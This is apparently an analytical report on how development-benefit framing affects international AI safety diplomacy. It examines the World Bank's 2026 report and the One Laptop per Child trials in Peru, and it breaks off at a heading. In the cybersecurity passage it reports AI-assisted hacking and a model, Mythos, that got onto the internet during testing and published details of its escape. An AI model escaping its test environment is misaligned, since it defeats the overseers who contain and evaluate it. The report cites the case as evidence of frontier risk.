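# How development-benefit framing shapes international AI safety diplomacy

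## The benefit argument in AI diplomacy and how to test it

Development-benefit framing presents artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a means to economic growth, better public services and international development goals, which makes access to AI the main question. Officials who use it point to shortages of teachers and doctors, and warn that poorer countries may get AI late or on bad terms. The World Bank makes this argument in its 2026 World Development Report, and governments made it at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 and at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that July.

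Testing the benefit argument requires checking both whether AI delivers the benefits and how the promise of them affects safety negotiations. These questions are linked because a government that accepts a safety duty in return for a benefit has made a poor bargain if the benefit never arrives.

### What a frame does in a negotiation

In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more noticeable to promote a particular view of a problem, its causes, its rights and wrongs, and its remedy. In the development frame for AI, the problem is unequal access, the cause is a shortage of computing power, skills and data, the wrong is exclusion, and the remedy is sharing.

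Entman's main illustration is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the safer choice as saving 200 people, 72 per cent picked it, compared with 22 per cent when they described it as 400 deaths. Entman adds that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes, and that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone.

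Diplomats know the issues better than experimental subjects do, so in a negotiation the effect probably works more through procedure than through psychology. Climate talks offer a precedent. Finance ministries had long treated climate policy as spending to avoid. Skovgaard (2012) found in *Learning about Climate Change* that they joined the talks in growing numbers largely because of a rival frame, which treated climate change as a market failure, a cost that market prices leave out. The older view survived, and the two clashed within and between ministries.

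The forum also mattered, since a country's position depended partly on which of its ministries took part. According to *G20 and climate finance*, discussing climate finance in an economic body led to an economic framing that emphasised efficiency. This appealed more to developing countries' finance ministers than to their climate negotiators, most of whom wanted only public money to count towards the 100 billion dollar climate finance target. The negotiators lost that point, while finance ministries in rich countries accepted a target that many of them had first opposed.

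The same mechanism could apply to AI. If governments treat AI as a development matter, ministries of planning, education and telecommunications have reason to attend, delegates measure success by the number of users reached, and money goes to capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, data, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. If they treat it as a hazard, security agencies and testing institutes attend, and funding goes to them. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) weighed this choice for the summits in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. An agenda limited to the safety of advanced AI allows concentrated progress but can look too negative. A very broad agenda attracts more participants but shifts attention away from the few companies that build the most capable systems.

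### The goals, the countries and two kinds of safety

The usual measure of development is the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals with 169 targets for 2030. UN members adopted them without a vote on 25 September 2015, in the UN General Assembly's *Transforming our world* (2015). Progress is poor, which helps explain the interest in a technology that might speed it up. In July 2026, according to UNRIC's *SDGs*, a summary from the UN's regional information centre, 36 per cent of targets were on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent were moving too slowly and 15 per cent had gone backwards. Those shares cover the 139 targets with trend data, according to the UN Statistics Division's *SDGs Report Key Messages 2026* (2026). The goals predate today's AI and contain no target for its safety, so a negotiator who measures success by them alone has no target against which to record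 a safety failure.

"Global South" is a political label for the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. These countries hold different views of AI, even within Africa. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) found official statements ranging from cautious in Morocco to enthusiastic in Ethiopia, with Morocco rated high on attention to safety and Ethiopia low.

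"Safety" also has two meanings that need to be separated. Near-term safety means protection against harms from systems already in use, such as fraud, disinformation, bias and wrong medical advice. For example, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. Frontier safety means protection against severe harms from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Those harms include misuse, loss of human control and concentration of power.

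Attention to frontier safety and attention to near-term safety can move in opposite directions, even in the same document. The *International AI Safety Report* is a scientific review that governments set up after the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the review's scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier. Partly because a new UN scientific panel would look at broader concerns, it left out bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. This gave frontier safety more space at the expense of some near-term concerns, though the report still covered fraud and manipulation.

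African governments, by contrast, emphasize development more than safety in their AI strategies. Iluobe and Selvan read the strategies of thirteen countries and the African Union, and rated all fourteen high on development. Eight scored medium or better on safety, but nearly all of their safety content concerned disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. The strategies hardly mentioned concentrated power or the risks of frontier models. A single safety score would therefore overstate how similar they are to Bengio and colleagues' review.

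### Displacement, exchange or mutual support

Benefits and safety can be related in three ways, each of which should leave different evidence. Attention to benefits may take time, space in agreements or money away from safety (displacement). Richer states may provide benefits in return for safety commitments (exchange). Or countries that want the benefits may come to want safety too, because unsafe systems do not provide them (mutual support).

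| Relation | In texts | In budgets | In obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Safety passages shrink or turn vague as benefit passages grow | Access programmes grow while money for testing and oversight falls | Firm duties give way to voluntary ones |
| Exchange | One instrument contains both the benefit and the duty, and ties them together | Funders pay for access and for checks on compliance | A state that breaks its duty can lose the benefit |
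| Mutual support | Countries seeking AI ask for tests and standards themselves | Development projects set money aside for evaluation and safeguards | The same countries propose or join safety rules without a side payment |

Choosing between these readings is harder than the table suggests. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes a continued move "away from governance and safety toward innovation" at the New Delhi summit, while Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) quotes the summit's declaration, which calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational" to AI's benefits. Even where safety has clearly become a lower priority, development talk may not be the cause. Alanoca and Okolo link the earlier Paris summit to a deregulatory mood in Washington and to governments promoting national AI champions, and either could push safety down an agenda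 even if nobody mentioned poor countries.

Measurement can also settle the answer in advance. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions to locate a body that China has proposed. They gave each principle 0, 0.5 or 1 for emphasis and combined the scores:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

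A text that gives full weight to development and safety and none to the other three scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a text that mentions none of the five. The index works for its original purpose of mapping political camps, but subtracting one score from the other builds in the trade-off that a test for displacement has to look for. Such a test needs separate scores for benefits and for each kind of safety, tracked from one text to the next. It also requires judgement about how much each passage matters. Entman criticised coders who simply add up positive and negative passages as if all counted equally, and in a treaty one binding duty outweighs a page of preamble.

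Some people defend displacement on the grounds that safety is a luxury good, so a government short of hospitals and electricity should assign its few officials to those first and turn to AI risk when it is richer. Iluobe and Selvan grant that this has some merit but give two replies. The first is that disinformation, surveillance and job losses have already reached African countries, so AI risk there is largely a present problem. The second is that the choice between safety and opportunity is "largely artificial" and comes partly from technology companies' influence over government priorities. The first reply is strong for near-term safety but weaker for frontier safety, where a small state can do little alone and the harm from waiting is harder to see.

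Exchange has precedents in arms control. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of security agreements, lists benefit-sharing as one way such agreements attract members.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons supports peaceful chemistry and trains specialists. Its members must accept challenge inspections at short notice and can lose rights if they break the rules. These arrangements did not stop Syria from continuing to use chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. Members suspended its rights in 2021, but the case remains largely unresolved. Benefits may help persuade states to join, but compliance also requires inspection and enforcement.

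In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe an exchange in which states get access to AI benefits only if they adopt common safety rules. They also warn that wider access can spread dangerous capabilities, which could undo some of the safety gained from the rules. A declaration that covers benefits and safety in separate chapters is an exchange only if it makes one conditional on the other.

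The easiest claim to make is that safety and development benefits support each other. Bengio and colleagues argue that misuse and malfunctions erode trust and slow adoption, so countries must manage the risks to get the full benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise presents safety research as part of a trusted ecosystem in which people can "embrace AI with confidence". Governments can sign such statements without having to act on them. It would be better evidence if countries in the Global South asked for safety for their own reasons, as some researchers there do. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, call for an African AI Safety Institute and for tests in more than 25 African languages. Governments are further behind. Only 26.8 per cent of the states they measured showed any concrete activity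 on safety, accuracy or reliability.

The benefit argument also fits near-term safety better than catastrophic risk. A clinic whose chatbot gives wrong advice loses patients, and the health ministry hears about it, but the clinic's results don't change when a model helps someone on another continent make a pathogen. Iluobe and Selvan still see a link between the two kinds of risk, because widespread disinformation weakens the democratic oversight that might keep AI-enabled power in check.

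### How to test a development promise

Evaluators begin by separating outputs from outcomes. Outputs are what a project hands over, such as laptops or accounts. Outcomes are changes in people's lives, such as in their learning, health or income. Many progress reports consist mostly of outputs, partly because officials can count them within months.

An outcome says little about a tool's effect unless it is compared with what happened without the tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ministry puts an AI tutor into 100 schools and their average test score rises from 45 to 54 in a year. In 100 similar schools without the tutor, the average rises from 45 to 50. Scores in the first group would probably have risen five points anyway, so the tutor probably added about four.

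That sum works only if the two groups are alike. If keen head teachers volunteered for the tutor, their schools might have pulled ahead without it. In a randomised trial, researchers avoid this problem by assigning schools or people to the programme by lot. With enough schools or people, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can work out how large a gap chance alone would produce.

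Since tests have different scales, researchers express effects in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how widely scores are spread. If the SD in the invented schools is 20 points, the tutor's effect is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Effects in SDs can still mislead, because a test built around exercises from the software tends to overstate the software's benefit.

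The next step is to compare the cost per person. If the tutor yields 0.2 SD for 20 dollars a pupil and a simpler reading scheme yields 0.1 SD for 5 dollars, the scheme produces twice as much learning per dollar. The cost should include complements, the things a technology needs in order to work, such as electricity, trained staff, data and functioning institutions.

A benefit shown in a trial can also shrink or vanish in a national programme. Trials often have hand-picked staff and researchers who fix broken devices, while a national programme relies on ordinary staff and a maintenance budget that may be cut. For AI, the evidence on value for money is thin. A commentator in The National's *What the India AI summit taught us* (2026) complained that the field lacks the evaluation frameworks to show whether AI tools improve outcomes per dollar of aid, and is "taking it on faith" that they help.

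### What to ask of each case

For a development project, the questions follow from those tests:

- What did its backers promise, and by when?
- What did they deliver?
- What changed in people's lives, compared with what would have happened anyway?
- What did it cost per person, complements included?
- What safeguards protected users? An average gain can hide serious harm to a few.

For a diplomatic initiative there are four:

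- What benefit did governments or companies offer, and did they put money or access behind it?
- What safety duty did negotiators write down, for which kind of safety, and does it bind anyone?
- Who took part? In 2024 the UN estimated that only the seven G7 states were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, and that about a hundred states were party to none, as Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, recounts.
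- What followed? Laws, budgets, tests and inspections count for more here than a promise to meet again.

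## The World Bank's 2026 promise that AI will speed development

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published on 4 August 2026, is the fullest statement of the benefit argument. It examines what AI means for the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. The Bank lends to governments in poorer countries and publishes a World Development Report on one development topic each year. Gaurav Nayyar was the lead author, and Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, wrote the foreword.

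Their case starts from a shortage of experts. In 2019 sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians for every 10,000 people, against a world average of 16.7. Primary schools in low-income countries have about 40 pupils per teacher, compared with about 15 in rich countries. Training more doctors is expensive and takes most of a decade. Computers and robots mostly took over routine work, whereas AI can do some work that calls for judgement, such as reading a scan or diagnosing a diseased leaf. A nurse or a junior farm adviser could then handle tasks that used to need a specialist. Nayyar's team acknowledge that this is largely theory and that evidence on whether it happens in practice is still emerging.

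### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank says governments can adopt AI by using existing tools, adapt those tools to local languages, laws and conditions, or advance AI by building frontier models and the data centres behind them. Nayyar's team expect the largest gains from adaptation, but advise most countries to begin with adoption and put off advancing because of the cost. Five American companies alone expect to spend about 775 billion dollars on capital projects in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. Nayyar did leave some room for building models, telling The National (2026) that those built from scratch for local languages now do better in those languages than some of their competitors.

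The Bank stresses adaptation because imported tools often fail. In Nigeria, a medical AI tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A British model for sorting patients with suspected COVID-19 became much less accurate on data from Viet Nam. An eye-screening tool rejected more than a fifth of the photographs that nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images. The Bank favours "small AI", its term for narrow tools that run offline on a phone or that people can reach by voice or text from a basic handset.

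Gill's advice on where to start is in tension with the most appealing part of the promise. He opens the foreword with expert knowledge reaching millions of people by text message and voice call, in clinics, courts and schools and on farms. Later he recommends predictive AI in government back offices over generative AI in front-line services. Predictive AI forecasts or scores things, like the system that assigns more than 10,000 Kenyan court cases a year to mediators, while generative AI writes and converses. His caution is sensible because the main obstacle in back offices is poor data, whereas front-line services also lack internet access, local-language tools and trained staff, and mistakes there can hurt people.

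### The decade and the century

The headline claim is that AI "can do in a decade what might otherwise take a century". In the foreword, Gill applies this to extending costly medical, legal, educational and agricultural services to people who lack them. On its web page for the report, the World Bank uses the line in a heading that begins "Be optimistic", without specifying what AI would do. In its press release, the World Bank (2026) widens the claim to what developing countries in general could achieve if governments act swiftly on power, connectivity, skills and institutions.

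The Bank gives no calculation for any of these versions. It does not define a century of progress, choose a starting year or estimate how fast services would spread without AI. The overview's passage under the same heading cites as evidence the shortages of doctors and teachers, a list of tasks that AI can perform, and figures on how fast AI and earlier technologies spread. Steam engines reached lower-income countries about 80 years after rich ones, electricity after 40 years, and computers and the internet after 20. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

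Those figures measure how soon a technology arrives, which is an output in the sense used above. They do not reflect how few people have adopted it. By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones.

### What the growth estimates imply

The Bank's estimates of AI's effect on growth are much smaller than the headline suggests. The usual method multiplies AI's improvement to the tasks it affects by those tasks' share of the economy. In a hypothetical example, if AI cuts costs by 15 per cent on tasks worth 5 per cent of output, productivity rises by 0.75 per cent (0.15 × 0.05). The economist Daron Acemoglu used this method to estimate a total gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years for the United States. Other economists made more generous assumptions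 and got larger gains. Nayyar's team extended these estimates to 52 countries.

They then added the gains to forecasts of potential growth, the pace an economy can sustain. In their most optimistic scenario, the gains raise average potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 per cent a year in developing countries, and from 1.2 to 3.6 per cent in advanced economies.

In the Bank's best case, AI would help developing economies grow by 4.9 per cent a year, making them about 61 per cent larger after ten years. Without AI, at 4.1 per cent a year, the same growth might take just under twelve years. Fitting a century of growth at 4.1 per cent into ten years would require nearly 50 per cent a year. Access to a doctor's advice could improve much faster than national income, and that is closer to what Gill wrote, but he gives no estimate for it.

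In the same optimistic scenario, both developing and advanced economies end up richer, but developing economies catch up more slowly than they would without AI. Without AI, they grow 2.9 percentage points a year faster than advanced economies, and with it that lead shrinks to 1.3 points. Lower adoption accounts for about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains, so faster adoption would help, but Nayyar's team do not expect it to be fast enough. In their baseline, the gap between richer and poorer countries in the share of people using AI widens from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035.

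These forecasts assume that AI adoption stays at current rates and is spread evenly across industries, although firms in information technology and professional services use AI far more than others. They also assume that gains in single tasks carry over to whole economies. The World Bank cites studies of white-collar tasks with gains of 6 to 88 per cent, but the 88 per cent figure comes from a survey that asked software engineers how productive they felt. In a randomised trial, programmers with an AI assistant took 56 per cent less time on a task, which is still a large effect. Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues (2026) have since posted a reproducibility package, so other economists can rerun the analysis.

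The Bank had sounded warier in June, when it described the scale and distribution of AI's effect on growth as highly uncertain, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reported that these countries have heavy debts, weak investment and little capacity to build the infrastructure and skills they would need to benefit from AI. In August, Gill wrote that even the worst-case estimates would lift developing economies' potential growth above its average for the first half of the 2020s, a low bar given that he calls that average "dismal".

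### Jobs at risk and jobs that could improve

According to the World Bank, generative AI could automate 4.5 per cent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2 per cent in high-income ones. It could make workers more productive in another 16.2 per cent of jobs, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income countries.

These percentages describe what is technically possible. Researchers led by Pawel Gmyrek scored 3,123 tasks in 436 occupations on whether generative AI could perform them. The Bank treats occupations with high scores as open to automation and those with medium scores as open to enhancement. Nayyar's team point out that exposure is not the same as use, and that the scores involve judgement and leave out any new tasks AI might create.

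Gill's foreword puts the share of jobs susceptible to automation at less than a tenth in developing economies and more than a third in high-income ones. The first figure is compatible with 4.5 per cent, but the second is more than double the 14.2 per cent in the overview. The foreword doesn't explain the difference. It may use a lower threshold for counting an occupation as exposed, which would produce larger shares everywhere.

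A low risk of automation is also limited reassurance, because it reflects how many people do manual work on farms and in small shops, where generative AI has less to offer. The jobs at risk can be disproportionately important to growth. In Kenya, information technology, professional services and finance provided 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of growth between 2006 and 2019. In South Asia, generative AI has already cut monthly job listings by about 20 per cent in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace.

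### Three examples and the studies behind them

Gill writes that AI monsoon forecasts saved small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana as much as $560 each. But according to the overview, only some farmers had net savings of up to $560, while others responded to the forecasts by spending up to a third more on their farms.

The figures come from a randomised trial by Fiona Burlig and colleagues in 250 villages. The researchers told farmers when the monsoon was forecast to begin, early enough for them to change their planting. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land. The 560 dollars applies to this group, so it is not an average saving for all farmers. Those who got good news spent more on inputs.

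The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, whose scientists predict the monsoon's onset with a statistical method based on temperature and humidity, not with AI in the sense the foreword implies. The trial is good evidence that farmers benefit from an accurate early forecast. AI may well make such forecasts better or cheaper, but this trial did not test how accurate AI forecasts are.

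Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the others a standard business guide. On average, the adviser made no difference to performance. Owners who were already doing well gained roughly 15 to 20 per cent, depending on the version of the paper, while those who had been doing badly lost roughly 8 to 10 per cent.

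In its overview, the World Bank mentions only that the adviser benefited businesses already doing well. The losses appear in the chapter on the economy, along with a likely reason. Weaker owners tended to follow generic advice even when it did not suit their business, while stronger ones pressed the chatbot for more specific advice. A ministry that gave the tool to every shopkeeper could therefore harm the people it most wanted to help, and would not see that harm in the average result.

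**Phone data and cash transfers in Bangladesh.** The Bank is more critical of AI in this case than the original study was. Emily Aiken and colleagues compared ways of choosing poor households for cash payments, including an algorithm that predicts poverty from mobile phone use and a conventional survey of household characteristics used as a proxy for income. The survey was more accurate, and the Bank presents the case as a warning. But Aiken and colleagues also found the algorithm more cost-effective for national programmes that must screen very large numbers of people. A survey team has to visit every household, while running the algorithm on a million phone records costs little more than running it on a thousand.

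The cheaper method still misses more of the poor, and it has no data on households without a phone. A government that chooses it needs to give people a way to appeal, which adds to the cost.

Elsewhere the foreword relies on output figures, reporting that AI helped a clinic in Bangladesh screen nearly 40 per cent more patients a day for eye damage from diabetes. More screening could plausibly reduce blindness, but patients also need treatment afterwards, which the figure does not cover.

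### Counting the development goals

Before the Bank's report, the best-known number on AI and development came from Ricardo Vinuesa and colleagues. In a 2020 article in *Nature Communications*, they concluded that AI could help achieve 134 of the 169 SDG targets, or 79 per cent, and hinder 59. These counts add up to 193, so AI could both help and hinder at least 24 targets.

Vinuesa and colleagues had experts from several fields look for published evidence that AI might affect each target, then settle the verdicts by discussion. They did not measure what AI had done for any of the targets. Each target counted equally, whether the possible effect was large or tiny. A diagnostic tool that had worked in a single hospital could put a health target on the list, even if most clinics in poor countries had no electricity to run it. The exercise was useful for showing where to look, and the researchers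 also counted the harms separately, a figure that people who quote only the 79 per cent leave out.

Official figures put 36 per cent of targets on track or making moderate progress in July 2026, though some of these may still be missed. The figure measures change, but pandemic, war and debt have all affected it, so it cannot show whether AI has helped.

### What the chapters add to the foreword

The Bank examined a similar promise in its *World Development Report 2016*, on the internet and mobile phones. The report found that digital technologies had spread quickly, but that many developing countries missed much of the benefit because they lacked supporting conditions, which the Bank called "analog complements". Many of these are still absent. About a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no regular electricity, and two-thirds have no consistent internet access. Nearly nine in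 ten of the region's ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text, which limits what they can learn from a tutor that works by text message.

Nayyar's team also concede that definitive evidence that AI speeds up growth or improves services at scale is hard to find. In health care, fewer than 0.2 per cent of the articles they cite measured effects on care in poorer settings. Governments are poorly placed to fill the gap, as more than half of the agencies in the Bank's survey had no way to evaluate their AI systems' performance.

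Many developing countries have modern privacy and consumer protection laws but lack the money and staff to enforce them. The World Bank advises governments to begin with voluntary industry standards and to use existing laws where those fall short. It argues that technical experts write the standards and can update them faster than a parliament can pass a law. It also admits that companies may neglect wider social risks when money is at stake, and that developing countries have little say in how the standards are written. Voluntary standards are cheap for a government with few inspectors, but they depend on vendors' goodwill, and the laws meant to back them up are the ones the government already struggles to enforce.

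### Should poorer countries leave catastrophic risk to richer ones?

Gill ends the foreword by telling developing countries to let the rich world "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity". He thinks they should ask whether they will be late to another technological revolution. He points out that Britain was about four times richer per person than India when the Industrial Revolution began and ten times richer by the end of the twentieth century. With development progress at a 75-year low, he sees nothing with as much potential as AI to revive it. He also lists dangers: lost call-centre jobs, pressure on electricity and water, dependence on foreign suppliers, misinformation and political repression. He argues that these make early action more urgent.

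This division of labour is defensible because a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the frontier models, and a ministry in Malawi can do little to make them safer.

Harm from AI can reach countries that don't build the models. In a box on cybersecurity, the World Bank recounts how hackers used Anthropic's Claude against Mexican government agencies in December 2025 and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Other hackers used widely available AI tools to breach 600 firewalls across dozens of countries. A more capable Anthropic model, Mythos, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major web browser tested. During testing, it also got onto the internet and published details of its escape. The Bank concludes that developing countries are especially vulnerable because they typically have few specialists who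 can detect and respond to attacks. Costa Rica declared a national emergency after a ransomware attack in 2022, before tools like these existed.

These cases involve misuse and loss of control, which are frontier safety problems. Gill may have meant only human extinction, and a government can protect its tax records without taking a view on that. In practice, though, extinction risk and data security are hard to separate. A test of whether a new model can break into computer networks matters to people who worry about catastrophe, and it would also help a tax authority anticipate what attackers may soon be able to do.

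African researchers had already questioned the idea that safety can wait, though not in reply to Gill. Segun, Adams and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute that would let African governments test AI systems themselves rather than depend on assessments made elsewhere.

The Bank's chapters also give developing countries a larger role than the foreword does. Nayyar's team urge them to take an active part in the UN's Global Dialogue and in setting technical standards, and argue that people who do not trust AI are less likely to use it productively. This is an argument that near-term safety and development support each other. Gill's advice, however, amounts to letting development displace frontier safety. A government that followed it could send delegates to Geneva with detailed requests for computing power and training but no position on how anyone should test the most capable models.

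## One Laptop per Child in Peru

About twenty years before the World Bank's report, governments heard a similar promise about cheap laptops at another UN meeting. Researchers have since followed the results for a decade. On 16 November 2005, at the World Summit on the Information Society in Tunis, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan unveiled a small green laptop powered by a wind-up crank. Sandrasagra (2005) reported from the summit that Annan easily broke the crank. Nicholas Negroponte, co-founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), joined Annan at the unveiling. His non-profit, One Laptop per Child (OLPC), planned to sell the laptop to governments for 100 dollars.

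In *Secretary-General's remarks at media event for "One Laptop Per Child"*, Annan (2005) said the laptop held "the promise of major advances in economic and social development". He expected children to learn by doing and to teach one another. Governments and donors would pay for the laptops, and education ministries would distribute them as they did textbooks. He urged the leaders present to make the project part of their plans, but did not say how anyone would check whether children learned more.

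Negroponte saw less of a role for schools. "It's not about training teachers," he told a conference in 2007 (quoted in Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma, *One laptop per child*, 2009). He wanted to rely on the children themselves. OLPC's principles required that every child aged 6 to 12 own a laptop, that the laptops connect to a network and that the software be free. Its website gave little guidance on how a teacher might use the laptops in a lesson.

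### Pledges, orders and the price

Negroponte forecast shipments of 100 to 150 million laptops a year by the end of 2007. By June 2009, according to Kraemer and colleagues, OLPC had distributed a few hundred thousand. Brazil, Libya and Nigeria had each committed early on to buy a million, but none kept the commitment. Nigeria backed out partly because the laptop no longer cost 100 dollars. Libya chose a rival laptop from Intel, whose offer included teacher training.

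Uruguay placed the first firm order in October 2007, for 100,000 laptops at 188 dollars each. MercoPress' *Uruguay becomes first country to order the "$100 laptop"* (2007) reported that Negroponte conceded he had underestimated the difference between shaking a president's hand and receiving a cheque. Peru signed for 260,000 laptops weeks later, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2007). It eventually took 902,000, more than any other country.

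Governments ended up paying about 200 dollars per laptop, which would put Peru's bill at roughly 180 million dollars, excluding training, repairs and extra software. A laptop cost nearly half of the 438 dollars or so that Peru was spending on each primary pupil per year.

Early reports were enthusiastic. *A bundle of joy in laptops* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2007) reported that pupils in the Andean village of Arahuay dozed off in front of their laptops at night, and that the school gained ten pupils when families heard the machines were coming. The article also warned that only about 4,000 of the 9,000 schools due to get laptops would have internet access, and Negroponte said the programme was incomplete without it.

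### The lottery in rural Peru

Peru's education ministry let Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues choose at random which schools would get laptops (*Technology and Child Development*, 2012). The researchers started with the ministry's list of poor rural schools that had electricity, grouped similar schools by region, size and share of over-age pupils, and then selected two-thirds of them.

Cristia's team later narrowed the sample to schools that taught in Spanish and had more than one teacher. They excluded one-teacher schools because the ministry wanted laptops in all of them. To save money, they kept only the eight largest regions where at least 80 per cent of the chosen schools had their laptops by August 2009. That left 319 schools, 209 with the programme and 110 without. Choosing regions where delivery had gone well probably biased the results in the programme's favour.

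The researchers tested pupils in October and November 2010, after about 15 months. By then the two groups of schools differed greatly in access and use:

| Measure | Laptop schools | Comparison schools |
|---|---|---|
| Computers per pupil | 1.18 | 0.12 |
| Pupils who used a computer at school in the past week | 82% | 26% |
| Pupils who used a computer at home in the past week | 42% | 4% |
| Teachers who attended the 40-hour laptop course | about 70% | 7% |

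Pupils in the laptop schools scored 0.003 SD higher across mathematics and language tests, which is effectively zero. The sample was large enough to rule out a gain above 0.11 SD, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Sixth-graders did somewhat better in mathematics, but Cristia's team warned that this could be luck because they had compared many subgroups.

Enrolment, attendance, homework and motivation did not improve either. Children did not spend more time reading, even though each laptop came with about 200 books, in villages where only a quarter of comparison pupils had more than five at home.

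The researchers also gave three tests of general thinking skills. Pupils in the laptop schools scored 0.11 SD higher at completing abstract patterns, 0.13 SD higher at listing words that start with a given letter, and 0.09 SD higher at matching symbols to numbers. Together these gains equalled about five months of normal development, but only the pattern result came close to statistical significance. Testers also allowed too much time for the word or symbol test in 40 per cent of schools, though equally often in both groups. In the journal version, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017) called the evidence on thinking skills inconclusive.

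### Ten years of school records

Fifteen months may be too short for teachers to learn how to use a new tool. In *Laptops in the Long Run*, Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) therefore followed 531 other schools from the same lottery, 296 with the programme and 235 without, using records up to 2019. From 2011 the government gave some laptops to the comparison schools too, and by 2019 those schools had about 0.4 laptops per pupil. For most of the period, the study therefore compares pupils who each had a laptop with pupils who shared a few.

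Scores in the national second-grade exams did not improve between 2009 and 2016. The summary *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026) rules out a gain above 0.05 standard deviations, less than half the upper limit in the earlier trial. Pupils in laptop schools were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enrol in university.

There were faint signs of harm. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by 1 percentage point, from about 87 per cent. The share who finished primary school on time fell by 2.1 points, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Second-graders had used the laptops for at most two years when they sat the exam, so the exam results are better evidence of whether schools improved than of how years of use affect a child. The completion and enrolment figures follow children for longer.

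Cueto's team also repeated the tests of thinking skills in 140 of the schools in 2013, after four years of the programme, and found no clear gain, which makes the encouraging result from 2010 look more like chance.

### Why lessons stayed the same

The usual explanation, that nobody trained the teachers, is only partly right. In the first trial, most teachers in laptop schools took the 40-hour course, and Cristia and colleagues found no sign that pupils of trained teachers had improved more. In the 2013 survey, teachers in laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to report training than those elsewhere, but they were no better at using the laptops, ordinary computers or the internet. A one-week course seems not to have been enough to change how teachers taught.

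Teachers also had little support for using the laptops in lessons. The ministry had loaded 39 applications, including a word processor, puzzles and music programs, but none was tied directly to the mathematics or language curriculum, and teachers got no clear instructions on which activity suited which lesson. Usage logs from the first trial showed that games and music made up about a third of the applications children opened. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that by 2013 teachers used computers in class for 3.7 hours a week in comparison schools and only 0.8 hours more in laptop schools, by their own account, a difference that could be due to chance. The ministry had also launched the programme without explaining it to the national teachers' union, whose members were supposed to change how they worked.

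Hardly any school in the first trial had internet access. The ministry had given priority to connected schools in 2008, then dropped that condition because most of the remaining poor schools had no connection. Better access might have helped a little. Cueto and colleagues cite a study by Leah Lakdawala and others, which found that Peruvian schools' scores rose by 0.06 to 0.11 standard deviations five years after they went online. However, that study did not assign connections at random, and a separate experiment that gave children in Lima laptops with internet access at home found no short-term gain in achievement.

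At first, fear of breakdowns limited use of the laptops more than breakdowns themselves did. About 13 per cent of the laptops malfunctioned during the first trial, and technicians or schools fixed roughly half of those. But the government would not replace a badly damaged or stolen laptop, and some parents believed they would have to pay for it. Many head teachers kept the laptops locked in school, and only about 40 per cent of pupils took them home regularly. From 2014, the number of laptops per pupil in the programme schools fell as machines broke or went missing.

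Children were supposed to own the laptops, but only 40 per cent of pupils took them home, so some supporters might say that Peru never tested the real idea. Cristia's team tried to allow for this by assuming that the whole effect came from those pupils and dividing it by their share, which still gives only about 0.01 SD (0.003 ÷ 0.4). The uncertainty grows by the same factor, so on that assumption a gain of a quarter of an SD remains possible.

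A trial in Lima tested home use more directly. Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues (2015), in *One Laptop per Child at Home*, gave about 1,000 laptops to primary school children chosen by lottery. The children became much better at using the laptop, by about 0.8 standard deviations, but did no better at school, and their teachers reported that they made less effort.

### Toyama's amplifier

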